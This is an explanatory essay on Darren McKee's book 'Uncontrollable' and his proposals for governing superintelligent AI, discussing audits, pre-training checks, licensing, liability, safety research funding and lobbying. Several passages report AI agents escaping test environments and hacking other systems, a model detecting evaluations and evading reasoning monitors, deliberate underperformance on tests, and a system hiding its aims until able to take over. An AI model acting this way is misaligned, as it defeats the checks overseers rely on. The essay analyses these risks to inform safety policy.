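# Darren McKee's proposals for managing the risk from superintelligent AI

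## Who McKee is and what his proposals aim at

Darren McKee is a Canadian policy adviser whose book *Uncontrollable: The Threat of Artificial Superintelligence and the Race to Save the World* appeared in November 2023. It introduces the risk from very advanced AI to readers new to the subject, and its last part covers what governments and ordinary people might do. Many AI safety researchers, and the heads of some leading AI companies, think that systems more capable than people could cause vast harm, up to human extinction. They disagree about how likely that is and what to do about it. Proposals range from voluntary testing to a worldwide ban on building more capable systems. McKee takes a position between these, wanting development to continue but under strong safety requirements.

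McKee came to the subject from policy work rather than computer science. In a written interview with the new-books website Writers N Authors, he said he had worked for more than 15 years as a policy adviser in fields including science and technology, behavioural science, and foresight (the structured study of possible futures). He holds master's degrees in experimental psychology and public administration. He also advises AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada), a network that works on AI policy, and hosts The Reality Check, a weekly podcast that examines popular myths. A bonus episode in 2025, two years after the book was published, carried its introduction and a note that AI safety was "still underrated yet imperative".

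Outside the book, the main public sources on his proposals are two interviews from around its release, his forum posts and comments, his 2025 review of another book on AI risk, and other people's reviews of *Uncontrollable*. The interviews are the exchange with Writers N Authors and a long conversation with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined* (2023). McKee tends to list several policies in a single sentence in both interviews, and his reviewers pick out the ones they want to criticise. These sources therefore cover only part of what the book's final part proposes, some of it second-hand.

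### The argument of the book

McKee (2023) argues in *Announcing New Beginner-friendly Book on AI Safety and Risk* that AI capabilities are rising quickly and that people may be unable to fully align or control advanced systems, which creates risk. Nobody knows how much time remains, so he considers it prudent to act now.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Control, as McKee uses the word, is the ability to stop the system if it does something else. His example of failed alignment is a program that someone set to play the video game Tetris without losing. It paused the game indefinitely, which the instruction allowed but hardly any human player would have thought of. His example of failing control is everyday technology. People choose their phones, but few could now give them up, or use one without accepting the maker's terms. The internet has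 no off switch, and shutting it down would be enormously costly. McKee expects that people will likewise adopt AI willingly because it is useful, then find that they have rebuilt so much around it that they cannot easily back out. Greenberg objected that the internet does not try to outwit anyone, whereas a capable AI agent might. McKee agreed, and said that this should make people more worried about AI than the comparison suggests.

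McKee told Clearer Thinking that the danger depends on several conditions holding at once. If a system were aligned, control would matter less. If people could reliably stop it, a failure of alignment would do limited damage. If capabilities grew slowly, there would be more time to work on both alignment and control. A policy could therefore aim at alignment, control or the pace of capability growth. McKee focuses mostly on the first two, while campaigners for a halt focus on the third.

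The book is less clear about how bad the outcome would be. In Bayesian Investor's *Uncontrollable* (2025), a largely admiring review, the blogger Peter McCluskey wrote that McKee does not quite explain how misalignment leads to extinction. From McKee's analysis alone, McCluskey would have expected people to end up safe but leading mediocre lives in the care of machines. He thought the omission forgivable in an introduction because few pending decisions depend on the difference between those outcomes. That seems right for modest measures such as testing, but less obviously so for measures that require large sacrifices, since the case for them depends heavily on how much there is to lose. The Charlatan, Carleton University's student newspaper, quoted a "10 percent chance" of human extinction from the book's chapter on risk, but cut the quotation so heavily that it is hard to tell whether the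 estimate is McKee's or one he took from experts.

According to McCluskey, McKee's book uses "superintelligence" in two senses. At first it means AI "more intelligent than most of us", and later it means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human expert. Both are weaker than the usual definition, which requires a system far beyond the best human minds in almost every field. The second is more useful because someone could in principle check it task by task. McCluskey adds that McKee plainly has in mind something that might be powerful enough to destroy the world. Expert-level performance does not by itself guarantee that much power. A thousand expert-level systems working quickly and together might have it, but that claim needs a separate argument.

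McKee's dates also shift. Early in the book he predicts superintelligence in 10 years, but after giving the expert-level definition he allows that it may take 10 or 30, which means 2033 or 2053 counting from publication. McCluskey's main complaint about the book is overconfidence, but he was fairly relaxed about this inconsistency because experts were just as unsure. He also pointed out that by January 2025 the leading companies had grown more confident of reaching superintelligence within five years, and wondered whether they knew more than other experts or were a group selected for optimism. The difference matters for policy because a country with 30 years can build a regulator, train its staff and revise the rules after the first mistakes, while one with ten, three of them already gone, has to rely largely on the institutions it already has.

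### Safe AI innovation

McKee calls his goal "safe AI innovation". He had already used the phrase in his interview with Writers N Authors, where he said that people need an informed opinion about AI to bring it about. His motive is partly democratic. On page 15 of the book, in a passage he later quoted on a forum, he warns readers that small groups largely decide how AI develops, and that those who do not engage will have their future decided for them. He made the same point to Greenberg, saying that no one elected the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the leading AI companies.

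The tools McKee has in mind have counterparts in other regulated industries. An evaluation tests what an AI model can do and how it behaves. In an audit, outsiders check a developer's models, tests and safety practices. Under licensing, a developer needs official permission to release certain models or to train them, which is the stage at which a model acquires its abilities from data. Liability is a legal duty to pay for the harm one's AI causes. Compute governance means tracking or limiting the chips and computing power that AI development requires. McKee thinks some duties, such as transparency, should apply to every AI company, but that the most important rules for advanced AI are those that hold multi-billion-dollar firms to account. These firms build frontier models, the most capable general models at any given time.

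A halt is a stop, by law or treaty, to the development of more capable AI. Pacing is deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it, and lies somewhere between a halt and ordinary regulation. *Uncontrollable* does not call for a halt. In a forum comment, McKee explained that he thought it better, "strategically", to argue for something desirable than to argue for a negative, "stop it all". He added that if the requirements for safe innovation are strong enough, they may slow or restrict development anyway.

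That qualification makes his position much harder to distinguish from a halt than the slogans suggest. Suppose a government required developers to demonstrate, before training a new model, that they could align and control it. McKee himself says that nobody may be able to do this fully for advanced systems. A strict reading of the rule would stop the training of such systems for as long as that remained true, while a lenient one would allow almost any model once the developer had completed the paperwork. Either policy could be called safe AI innovation, because the phrase states a general aim and leaves the strictness to the individual rules. McCluskey thought the book's suggestions fell at the lenient end, as ways to make people "think 10% more carefully" before carrying on much as before.

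McKee returned to the choice in 2025, when he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for shutting down AI progress altogether. He wrote that they argue "Not X", where X is further AI progress, while he argues "For Y", where Y is safe AI innovation. He thought a range of policies leading to Y was more likely to succeed than their proposal, though he conceded that both might belong in the "unlikely" category. This is a political judgement about what voters and governments could be persuaded to accept. It leaves open whether continued development under rules would be safer than a halt if both were possible.

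McKee takes a similar approach to building support. Some people who work on AI worry mainly about present harms such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy, others about extinction, and by 2023 the two groups were often hostile to each other. McKee suggested to Greenberg that each side list 5 to 15 policies it wants, and that they work together on any that appear on both lists. He expected a fair amount of overlap. For instance, a better understanding of how AI systems reach their decisions would help with both kinds of problem. Such a coalition can unite more easily around a call for safe innovation than a call to stop, which many people worried about bias have no particular reason to support.

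The book's title and cover are less conciliatory than McKee's policy proposals. While writing the book, he told another forum user that it would probably be less alarmist than that user's own post but would try to convey the urgency. He considered putting a question mark in the title, but the final version has none. McKee defended the title and cover by arguing that the facts are alarming, since company heads themselves say their product could lead to extinction. He described the book's contents as "more nuanced and cautious".

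### Acting without knowing

McKee argues for acting now even though the dates and the danger are both very uncertain, and his reasoning owes much to his years as a foresight analyst. Forecasters estimate the probability that a particular event will happen by a particular date, while foresight analysts work through a range of plausible futures. They might suppose that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board, arrives in 10, 20 or 30 years, then ask what must have happened along the way and what people should have done beforehand. The purpose is to expose assumptions that the participants did not know they held. McKee likes to point out that *The Economist*'s preview of 2020, published in late 2019, did not mention a pandemic.

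Insurers can price car accidents because there have been so many, but advanced AI has no such record to forecast from. McKee told Clearer Thinking that "everyone is kind of guessing" as a result, though some guesses are better than others. He looks at surveys of experts, the views of leading figures on both sides and the forecasting site Metaculus, but treats none of them as decisive. He also separates the question of when highly capable AI will arrive from how dangerous it will be, because a person can expect it soon and still expect it to be harmless.

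McKee argues that nobody can stay neutral, because someone who declines to take a view, and so does nothing, acts the same way as someone who is sure there is no problem. Societies usually need years or decades to organise against a threat, so he argues that even a danger 20 years off calls for work today. He also asks whether people, if they must err, would rather be overprepared or underprepared.

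McKee's point about lead times is the most solid, although he had trouble defending his example. He had said that the world was in no better position for the next pandemic after COVID-19. Greenberg doubted that he really believed this, and McKee then said only that the picture was mixed. His point about neutrality proves less than it seems to. Greenberg observed that attention is limited and that doing nothing is a sensible default for most of the world's problems, which McKee accepted as fair. Everyone is "not choosing" about thousands of possible dangers at any moment, so singling out AI requires some reason to think the danger large or likely. The argument then depends again on estimates of the risk, rather than on uncertainty about it. Those estimates may well be enough, since McKee mentions chances of great harm of between 1 and 10 percent, and people routinely insure against much smaller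 risks.

The question about over- and underpreparing has a similar limit, because its force depends on how much harm preparing too much would do. Extra safety research that turns out to be unnecessary wastes some money, but an unnecessary long halt could do much more harm. McCluskey notes that for someone who expects to die within a few years, even a 1 percent chance that AI will add centuries to human life is worth a lot.

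The argument supports taking precautions, most clearly those that take few resources, but it does not settle which ones to take. An advocate of a halt could accept every premise and conclude that uncertainty about a possible catastrophe is the best reason to stop. McKee concedes something similar about his own method, saying that foresight "doesn't lead to obvious policy recommendations". The gap between the argument and a specific policy showed when Greenberg asked whether transparency and testing would prevent general AI from arriving, or even reveal that it was about to. McKee pointed to partial successes such as the agreements on landmines and the ozone layer, and said that an effort with only a 10 percent chance of working would still be worth making, since the alternative was not to try. That is a good reply to someone who would do nothing, but someone with a different policy and better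 odds would want to hear how McKee's would work.

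## Rules for companies that build the most powerful models

When Greenberg asked what anyone could do about the danger, McKee listed audits, evaluations, licensing, more transparency and better security at AI companies. He added liability for harm when he spoke to Writers N Authors, and his book also proposes compulsory labels on AI-generated content, according to the review in Bayesian Investor. He says little about how these rules would work, leaving open which models they would cover, who would enforce them and what would happen to a company that broke them. Governments have since decided some of these questions but avoided others.

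### Audits and evaluations

McKee wants "meaningful and robust" audits and evaluations of powerful models. For audits to meet that standard, testers need proper access to the model, enough time and some independence from its developer. An audit also means little if a bad result has no consequences.

In the United States, government testing is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates frontier models before release if the developer agrees. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, and many other leading companies joined in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

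Outside audits are newer. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They do not need minimum internal standards for their safety controls until January 31, so the auditors may arrive a month before there are definite standards to audit against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. As with financial audits, the companies hire the auditors directly, but no comparable law backs these audits.

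The European Union has gone further than the American accord, which has neither a regulator nor a penalty. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Checks before training

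McKee made his most specific proposal in reply to an objection from Greenberg on Clearer Thinking. Greenberg said an agency might rely on tests that had worked for several generations of models, but those tests could miss a sudden jump from reasonably intelligent to superintelligent in the next one. McKee agreed that such leaps were a primary concern. He proposed that companies should have to pass safety checks before they train a model as well as before they release it. They should also write down in detail what they expect the model to be able to do at a given level of training or computing power.

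Release is late to start checking a model. By then the company has spent the money to build it, staff may already be using it, and a thief could have copied it. A model can also do damage before it has any customers. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

An inspector cannot test a model before it is trained, but can look at the company's security, its plans for stopping the run, the results from smaller models and its forecast of what the new one will do. McKee asks only for as much analysis as is possible at that stage. The forecast is useful because the inspector can check it later. McKee compares it to pre-registration in science, where researchers record their hypothesis before collecting data so that they cannot quietly change it afterwards. If a company predicts that a model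 with five times the computing power will have abilities A to G, and is mostly right, it has earned some trust. If it is completely wrong, it does not understand what it is building and should have less freedom to build it.

McKee does not say how to score the forecasts. In one possible scheme, with invented numbers, a company plans a model with five times the compute of its last one and gives the regulator seven predictions, which outside testers check after training.

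| | Prediction before training | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fixes at least 70% of a set of software bugs | 74% | Hit |
| B | Completes at least half of a set of day-long programming jobs | 55% | Hit |
| C | Translates at least 90% of test contracts without serious error | 93% | Hit |
| D | Passes a university chemistry exam | Passed | Hit |
| E | Cannot plan a laboratory experiment without help | Could not | Hit |
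| F | Answers at least 80% of a set of medical questions correctly | 71% | Miss: weaker than predicted |
| G | Finds no more than 5% of the security flaws hidden in test programs | 31% | Miss: stronger than predicted |

The testers also find two abilities that nobody listed. The model can write working attacks on the flaws it discovers, and it can imitate a person's writing style after reading a few emails.

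Five of the company's seven predictions were correct, or 71 percent. If each unlisted ability counts as a failure of foresight, the score drops to five out of nine, or 56 percent. Neither figure reflects how serious the errors were. The poor medical score is mainly a commercial disappointment, but the company also underestimated the model's ability to find security flaws by a factor of six and did not foresee at all that it could exploit them, which is worse.

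Suppose the rule allows another fivefold increase in compute after six or more hits and no dangerous surprise. After four or five hits, or any dangerous surprise, the company may only double its compute and must pause partway through training to run tests. With fewer than four hits, it may not train anything larger until it has explained the misses. This company may therefore only double, so if its new model used 5 units of compute, the next may use 10 instead of 25. If it kept getting the same score, it could still reach 25 on its third run, but it would have to make and defend new predictions each time.

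A company could game this by predicting only easy things, or by listing every ability it could think of so that nothing counted as a surprise. Someone else would have to choose the questions, and the scoring would have to penalise estimates that were too high as well as too low. Seven predictions are also very few, since a company with a 50 percent chance of getting each one right would still get five or more right about 23 percent of the time. Large training runs are infrequent, so a reliable record would take years to build.

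Greenberg's objection still partly holds. After a long run of gradual, well-predicted progress, a company would have the most freedom just before a sudden leap, when its record would be least useful as a guide. Greenberg also pointed out that models can develop abilities nobody had thought to measure, such as simple mathematics and coding in models trained to imitate internet text. McKee added that models trained mainly on English turned out to speak many languages, and said such cases were a reason to have more people evaluating models. His scheme cannot prevent the first surprise, but it can limit how far a company goes after one. If the first surprise might be catastrophic, a cap on the size of each step matters more than the company's past accuracy.

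The scoring also depends on the tests measuring what a model can really do. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report released with the model in November 2026, reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but one that deliberately held back on the security test above could turn prediction G from a miss into a hit. Its developer would then gain permission for a larger model based on a false result.

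American policy mostly starts later than McKee would like. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review of very capable models before release. The EU's AI Act comes a little closer. Article 52 requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training compute, but it does not require them to ask permission. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers also argue the Act does not cover testing before release, because it exempts research.

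### Licensing

McKee mentions licensing only in passing. He does not say whether companies would need a licence to train a model, release it, or both, although his call for checks before training suggests both.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that licensing would concentrate power dangerously. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer, will never cause harm, so regulators would let a few approved companies keep the full models and give everyone else a restricted service. People inside those companies would then have a large advantage over everyone else, including the governments meant to supervise them. A challenger would need permission just as it tried to match the leaders, and the licensing board would become so powerful that companies would have a strong incentive to capture it. Howard would rather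 regulate how people use models, particularly in high-risk fields such as medicine.

McKee's view that the rules for multi-billion-dollar firms matter most is a partial answer. A university or a start-up with a modest model would face some transparency duties and little else. This would not help the challenger Howard has in mind, because a company that catches up with the leaders would by then probably be large enough for the strict rules to apply. Wealth is also an imperfect guide to danger, since a small firm might build a powerful model cheaply. The main duties in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and also have annual revenue above $500 million.

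Howard also argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The escaped agents make this less reassuring than it was in 2023. They were in use, but by their developers' own testers, so a rule that applied only once customers had access would not have covered them.

The United States has moved towards licensing without passing a licensing law. Just Security noted that Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, had suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", but the June 2 order explicitly authorised no mandatory licensing. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad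 launch.

Adam Conner concluded in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework was voluntary in name only. He thinks OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. He infers that motive from two episodes, but it is plausible. People with very different politics share his reading of the framework. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime" in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

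This differs a good deal from the kind of licence McKee seems to want. Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House has no plans to publish its framework and will share it only with companies that may take part. The benchmarks that decide which models count may stay classified. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, which models the framework covered and who could see it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that Amazon's complaint about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, had apparently prompted the action against Anthropic. The action was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold.

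Howard feared that companies would capture the licensing board. The more immediate problem in 2026 is how much discretion the president has. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing the other. He accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and court review. McKee's proposal would need similar safeguards. Just Security was more hopeful, because the order creates a government test for dangerous hacking ability, which any compulsory review would require.

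Canada, McKee's home country, has no licensing scheme. The federal government is extending existing law in areas such as privacy and online safety, according to the Canadian law firm BLG (2026), and has proposed a certificate for trustworthy AI products. BLG warns that voluntary certificates often become necessary in practice, especially for companies that sell to governments.

### Transparency and security

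McKee does not say what his transparency rules would make companies disclose, or to whom. California's SB 53, for example, requires the large developers it covers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is little to a company with revenue in the billions.

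The limited ambition is typical. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills failed while modest ones that mirrored existing company practice became law. Such laws make it harder for companies to abandon their own safety practices but require little that is new. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal to copy SB 53 and similar measures from New York and Illinois into federal law and then override state laws. Companies would gain a single national rule, but depending on how Congress wrote the law, states might be unable to try anything stricter later.

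The secrecy of the federal framework is also a problem here. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for enforceable AI rules, wrote in a post that Fortune quoted, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

McKee wants AI companies to strengthen their protection against hacking and other threats because what they are developing is so powerful. Licensing depends on this protection. As Howard points out, a trained model is a very large set of numbers, and anyone who steals a copy can run it while ignoring the conditions of the original developer's licence. McKee does not say how capable an attacker companies should be able to keep out, though stopping a foreign intelligence service costs far more than stopping ordinary criminals. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is similarly unspecific, requiring an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the riskiest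 general-purpose models. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased models but sets no minimum standard.

### Liability and labelling

McKee's liability proposal adds little to existing law if he means only liability for negligence. In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil explained that under ordinary American negligence law, a victim must prove that the developer neglected an established precaution that would have prevented the injury. A company that had run all the standard tests would probably avoid liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards might fail. Under strict liability, which courts apply to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers, the company would have to pay however careful it had been. Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to frontier AI too.

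Even strict liability stops working once the damage exceeds everything a company and its insurers can pay. Weil proposes charging extra damages for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. In an invented case, a developer can pay at most $1 billion and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, charging $1 billion per near miss covers the full risk. If there are only ten, the charge would have to be $100 billion per near miss, which the developer could not pay. A system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over might produce no near misses.

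McCluskey calls stronger liability one of the book's safer policies, but warns that if it slows American companies much, the most powerful AI may come from countries with weaker legal systems. Weil replies that foreign developers would still be liable when they hurt people in countries with strict rules. He concedes that victims might struggle to collect from a company with few assets there, and suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. His reply is fairly convincing for companies that want American customers but much less so for a laboratory backed by a foreign government.

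The law has moved only a little in this direction. SB 53 penalizes developers that break its rules but gives victims no new right to compensation. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to implement a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will then have to show that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless.

McCluskey thought compulsory labelling was the least impressive of McKee's policies. He wrote that it would help people spot amateur deepfakes, but that a professional disinformation agency or a misaligned superintelligence would probably ignore it. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act has a similar requirement. Such rules are useful against everyday deception but do very little about uncontrollable superintelligence, the main danger in McKee's book. People who worry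 mainly about present harms might well put them on the shared list of policies he proposed.

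## Money for safety research and what individuals can do

McKee wants governments to invest heavily in AI safety research as well as regulate companies, because they can only require safety measures that somebody has already invented. According to Bayesian Investor, his book proposes a moonshot programme to "develop safe, advanced AI in this decade", with significant public funding for alignment and related research. McKee told Clearer Thinking that people need more resources to work out how AI systems operate and how more powerful ones are likely to behave. In his interviews, he does not say how much the programme should cost or who should run it.

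The wording recalls President Kennedy's 1961 promise to land a man on the Moon before the decade was out. Kennedy gave his engineers more than eight years. McKee's deadline was six or seven years away when his book appeared, depending on whether the decade ends in 2029 or 2030, and is now three or four years away.

### How small the field is

McKee told Writers N Authors that the people developing AI outnumber safety researchers 100 to 1. He gave no source, and the ratio depends heavily on who counts as a developer. Estimates from 2022 suggest there were roughly 100 to 300 technical safety researchers and more than 100,000 people working on AI capabilities, which would make the ratio more than 300 to 1.

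By September 2025, AI safety organisations employed about 620 people on technical work and another 490 on policy, advocacy and forecasting. Those totals exclude most Chinese institutes and many university researchers who work on safety without using the label. The technical workforce had been growing by about 21 percent a year. At that rate it would double to around 1,240 in 2029, close to McKee's deadline.

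The imbalance looks smaller inside the leading companies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) compared their investment in safety roles to a "rounding error". According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is 3.4 percent, or about 28 other employees for each safety worker. But the other employees include people in sales and administration, who don't develop AI, and the companies may define safety work differently.

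Comparisons of spending vary even more. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page, attributes a 10,000 to 1 ratio of capabilities investment to safety investment to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It compares more than $100 billion of company spending with about $10 million of public AI safety research. The same page estimates spending on all safety research worldwide at $250 million to $400 million, which would lower the ratio to between 250 and 400 to 1.

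These ratios show that a government could enlarge the field considerably for a modest sum, but not how much safety research would be enough. If each researcher costs $300,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, doubling the 2025 technical workforce would cost about $190 million a year.

Finding good people to hire would take longer. Training fellowships in AI safety were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, several times the field's technical workforce in 2025, and many accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. The field lacks enough senior researchers to supervise these graduates. A sudden increase in funding might therefore do more at first by drawing experienced scientists from other fields than by training more beginners.

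### What governments have committed

Public programmes are still far from a moonshot. EA Crux Project lists $100 million for the UK's AI institute from 2023, $50 million for Canada's from 2024 and $10 million for the American one from 2024, though the UK figure is almost certainly in pounds and the Canadian one in Canadian dollars. These are launch commitments, not annual budgets for 2026. Canada's money covers five years, or about C$10 million a year. By comparison, NASA received more than 4 percent of US federal spending at the height of the Apollo programme.

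The AI safety institutes do not spend all their money on alignment. In March 2025 the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute observed that the United States and Britain were shifting towards protecting AI systems and supporting innovation. Britain had just renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Security work is useful, and McKee wants more of it, but protecting a model from theft does not teach a government how to make the model do what people intend.

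The case for public money is that companies have weak reasons to do enough safety research themselves. The International Center for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* calls safe AI an "unsolved scientific problem" and argues that policymakers should take the lead because industry is unlikely to prioritise it. Companies benefit from models that follow instructions, because customers want them, but have less reason to fund research that might mainly show they should not release a product.

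### The Apollo comparison

McCluskey thought research funding was the policy in McKee's book that came closest to a moonshot. He objected that Apollo employed rocket scientists who had already proved their expertise. Many people in alignment believe they are experts, but they are far from agreeing on which approaches are promising, and McKee gives no plan for deciding whom to trust. McCluskey guessed that researchers had already found a few strategies that would keep people safe, but that their arguments were so weak that most other researchers rejected them.

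David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who now campaigns against the race to superintelligence, has called many of the field's methods "silly" and "BS", according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*. He and someone who works on those methods would give a government very different advice on how to spend its research budget.

The description of the alignment problem has changed since McKee wrote. He introduces alignment through Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm. McKee asks whether a robot bound by that law could perform surgery, since removing a tumour means cutting the patient open. McCluskey replied that current AI systems have enough common sense to handle that question. He worried more about how thoroughly developers can change what a model pursues, and whether companies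 will care enough to resolve conflicts between the rules and other pressures on the model's goals. A programme that had spent all its money in 2023 on teaching machines what people mean would have funded the part of the problem that was already getting easier.

An obvious response is to fund several rival approaches. Suppose a government funds ten, each with an independent 10 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 65 percent, compared with 10 percent if it funds only one. In practice the gain would be smaller, because researchers who share the same assumptions tend to fail together.

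The government must also find out which approach works. Suppose one in ten approaches is sound, and the government's test passes 90 percent of sound approaches but also 20 percent of unsound ones. An approach that passes has a 33 percent chance of being sound. Funding twenty approaches instead of ten would raise the chance that at least one is sound to 88 percent, but an approach that passed would still have a 33 percent chance of being sound. A better test that passed only 2 percent of unsound approaches would raise that chance to 83 percent.

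Apollo's engineers could test their work more easily, because rockets usually fail visibly and NASA flew uncrewed missions before it risked astronauts. An AI model that detects a test may behave well only until the test is over. McCluskey's objection therefore doesn't refute McKee's proposal, but it does mean that much of the money should go into better ways of checking alignment methods. Researchers could, for instance, train small models with a known hidden flaw and see which checks find it.

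Someone still has to set priorities for the research, and Canada has given part of that job to a panel chaired by Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers. According to the Government of Canada's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*, the panel advises the Canadian AI Safety Institute on its research priorities and meets every six to eight weeks. Its members include specialists in algorithmic fairness and people who study dangerous behaviour in advanced models. Several have worked for AI companies, and members must withdraw from discussions where they have a conflict of interest. The panel gives the government a regular way to hear disagreements and change course, though it cannot make the experts agree. McKee's moonshot would need a similar body with control over a much larger budget.

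### What McKee asks of readers

McKee also asks individuals to contact their elected representatives, tell other people about the risk, volunteer, donate and consider working in AI safety. He thinks contacting representatives is likely to be the most effective.

McKee's other requests are mostly starting points. He asks readers to share what they have learned from the book with friends. The Charlatan mentions the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, as a place to donate. For career advice, the book points readers to the website 80,000 Hours. McCluskey noted that the site's reliability had since become controversial, linking to a call for it to remove OpenAI from its job board. The dispute matters because a reader who takes a job at a leading AI company in order to help might make its models safer, or might mainly help it build more powerful ones.

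McKee's suggestion that readers contact their representatives is only slightly more specific. He wants them to push for policies that "seem to be safety oriented", and elsewhere he recommends that organisations campaign for audits, liability and controls on computing power. A reader could ask for these measures in a letter, but would still have to find out which bill was under discussion and who could change it.

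ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, gives more practical help. British supporters can use an automated form in its *How to Help* to find and email their MP. In *Ways to take action*, the group also advises contacting members of technology committees and their staff, referring to upcoming votes and following up politely.

### Whether contacting politicians works

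There is good evidence that messages from constituents can change votes, at least in American state legislatures. Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University studied two real campaigns, in New Hampshire and Michigan, according to MSUToday (2023). The researchers randomly assigned legislators to receive either volunteers' messages supporting a coming bill or no messages, then compared how the two groups voted.

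*Writing Your Representatives*, a review that covers both experiments, reports that volunteers' emails in New Hampshire raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points, with an average of only three messages per legislator. In Michigan, where volunteers telephoned, the increase was 12 points. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, reported that the Michigan effect did not depend on the legislator's party or gender, or on how competitive the district was. A 12-point increase means about six extra votes for every 50 legislators contacted, which is enough to decide a close vote.

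Both experiments were small, since Michigan's whole legislature has only 148 members, so the true effects could be well above or below these figures. The bills concerned smoke-free workplaces and school bullying, and no industry as rich as AI fought over either at the same scale. A member of New Hampshire's House represents only about 3,400 people, so three emails may stand out. A Canadian MP represents roughly 120,000 and nearly always votes with the party, so persuading one backbencher may change nothing unless the message also reaches a minister.

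The most important difference is that Bergan's volunteers asked for a vote on a particular bill. Someone who follows McKee's advice and asks an MP to take AI safety seriously may get a sympathetic reply that commits the MP to nothing.

Making it easier to contact legislators can also make each message less valuable. According to *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, interest groups can now generate 10,000 emails for about the cost of 100. Legislators receive so many form letters that their offices have had to find new ways to process and interpret them. ControlAI's automated form will probably get more people to write, but a reader with half an hour would do better to write a personal letter or ask for a meeting.

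ControlAI's staff also brief lawmakers directly, and by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. That is impressive for a small group working on a subject that few politicians had discussed three years earlier. These endorsements are weaker evidence than Bergan's, because nobody knows how many parliamentarians would have signed without a briefing, and signing a statement carries much less risk for a politician than voting against the party.

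Expert briefings may also work less well than messages from voters. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and found that the lobbyists' policy expertise had no detectable effect. AI might be an exception, since many lawmakers know little about it and have not yet taken a side. Still, the experiments give some support to McKee's emphasis on ordinary citizens, who can offer a politician their votes, unlike experts from outside the district.

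### Reasons for hope

McKee does not want readers to feel that all this is futile. He gave Clearer Thinking two reasons for hope: many of the unsolved problems may still be solvable, and people are far more likely to find solutions if they look for them.

One reader, who admired the book enough to give away copies, found these reasons a little disappointing, though he blamed the situation more than McKee. The complaint is fair. Not knowing whether alignment is solvable is no reason to think that it probably is. The second reason is a sound argument for funding research and writing to politicians, but even if looking for a solution doubled the chance of finding one, that could mean an increase from only 1 percent to 2.

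The book prompted McCluskey to rethink alignment in light of newer evidence about how AI systems work. He lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction this century from 15 percent to 12, and raised his estimate of the chance of a safe but disappointing future to 10 percent.

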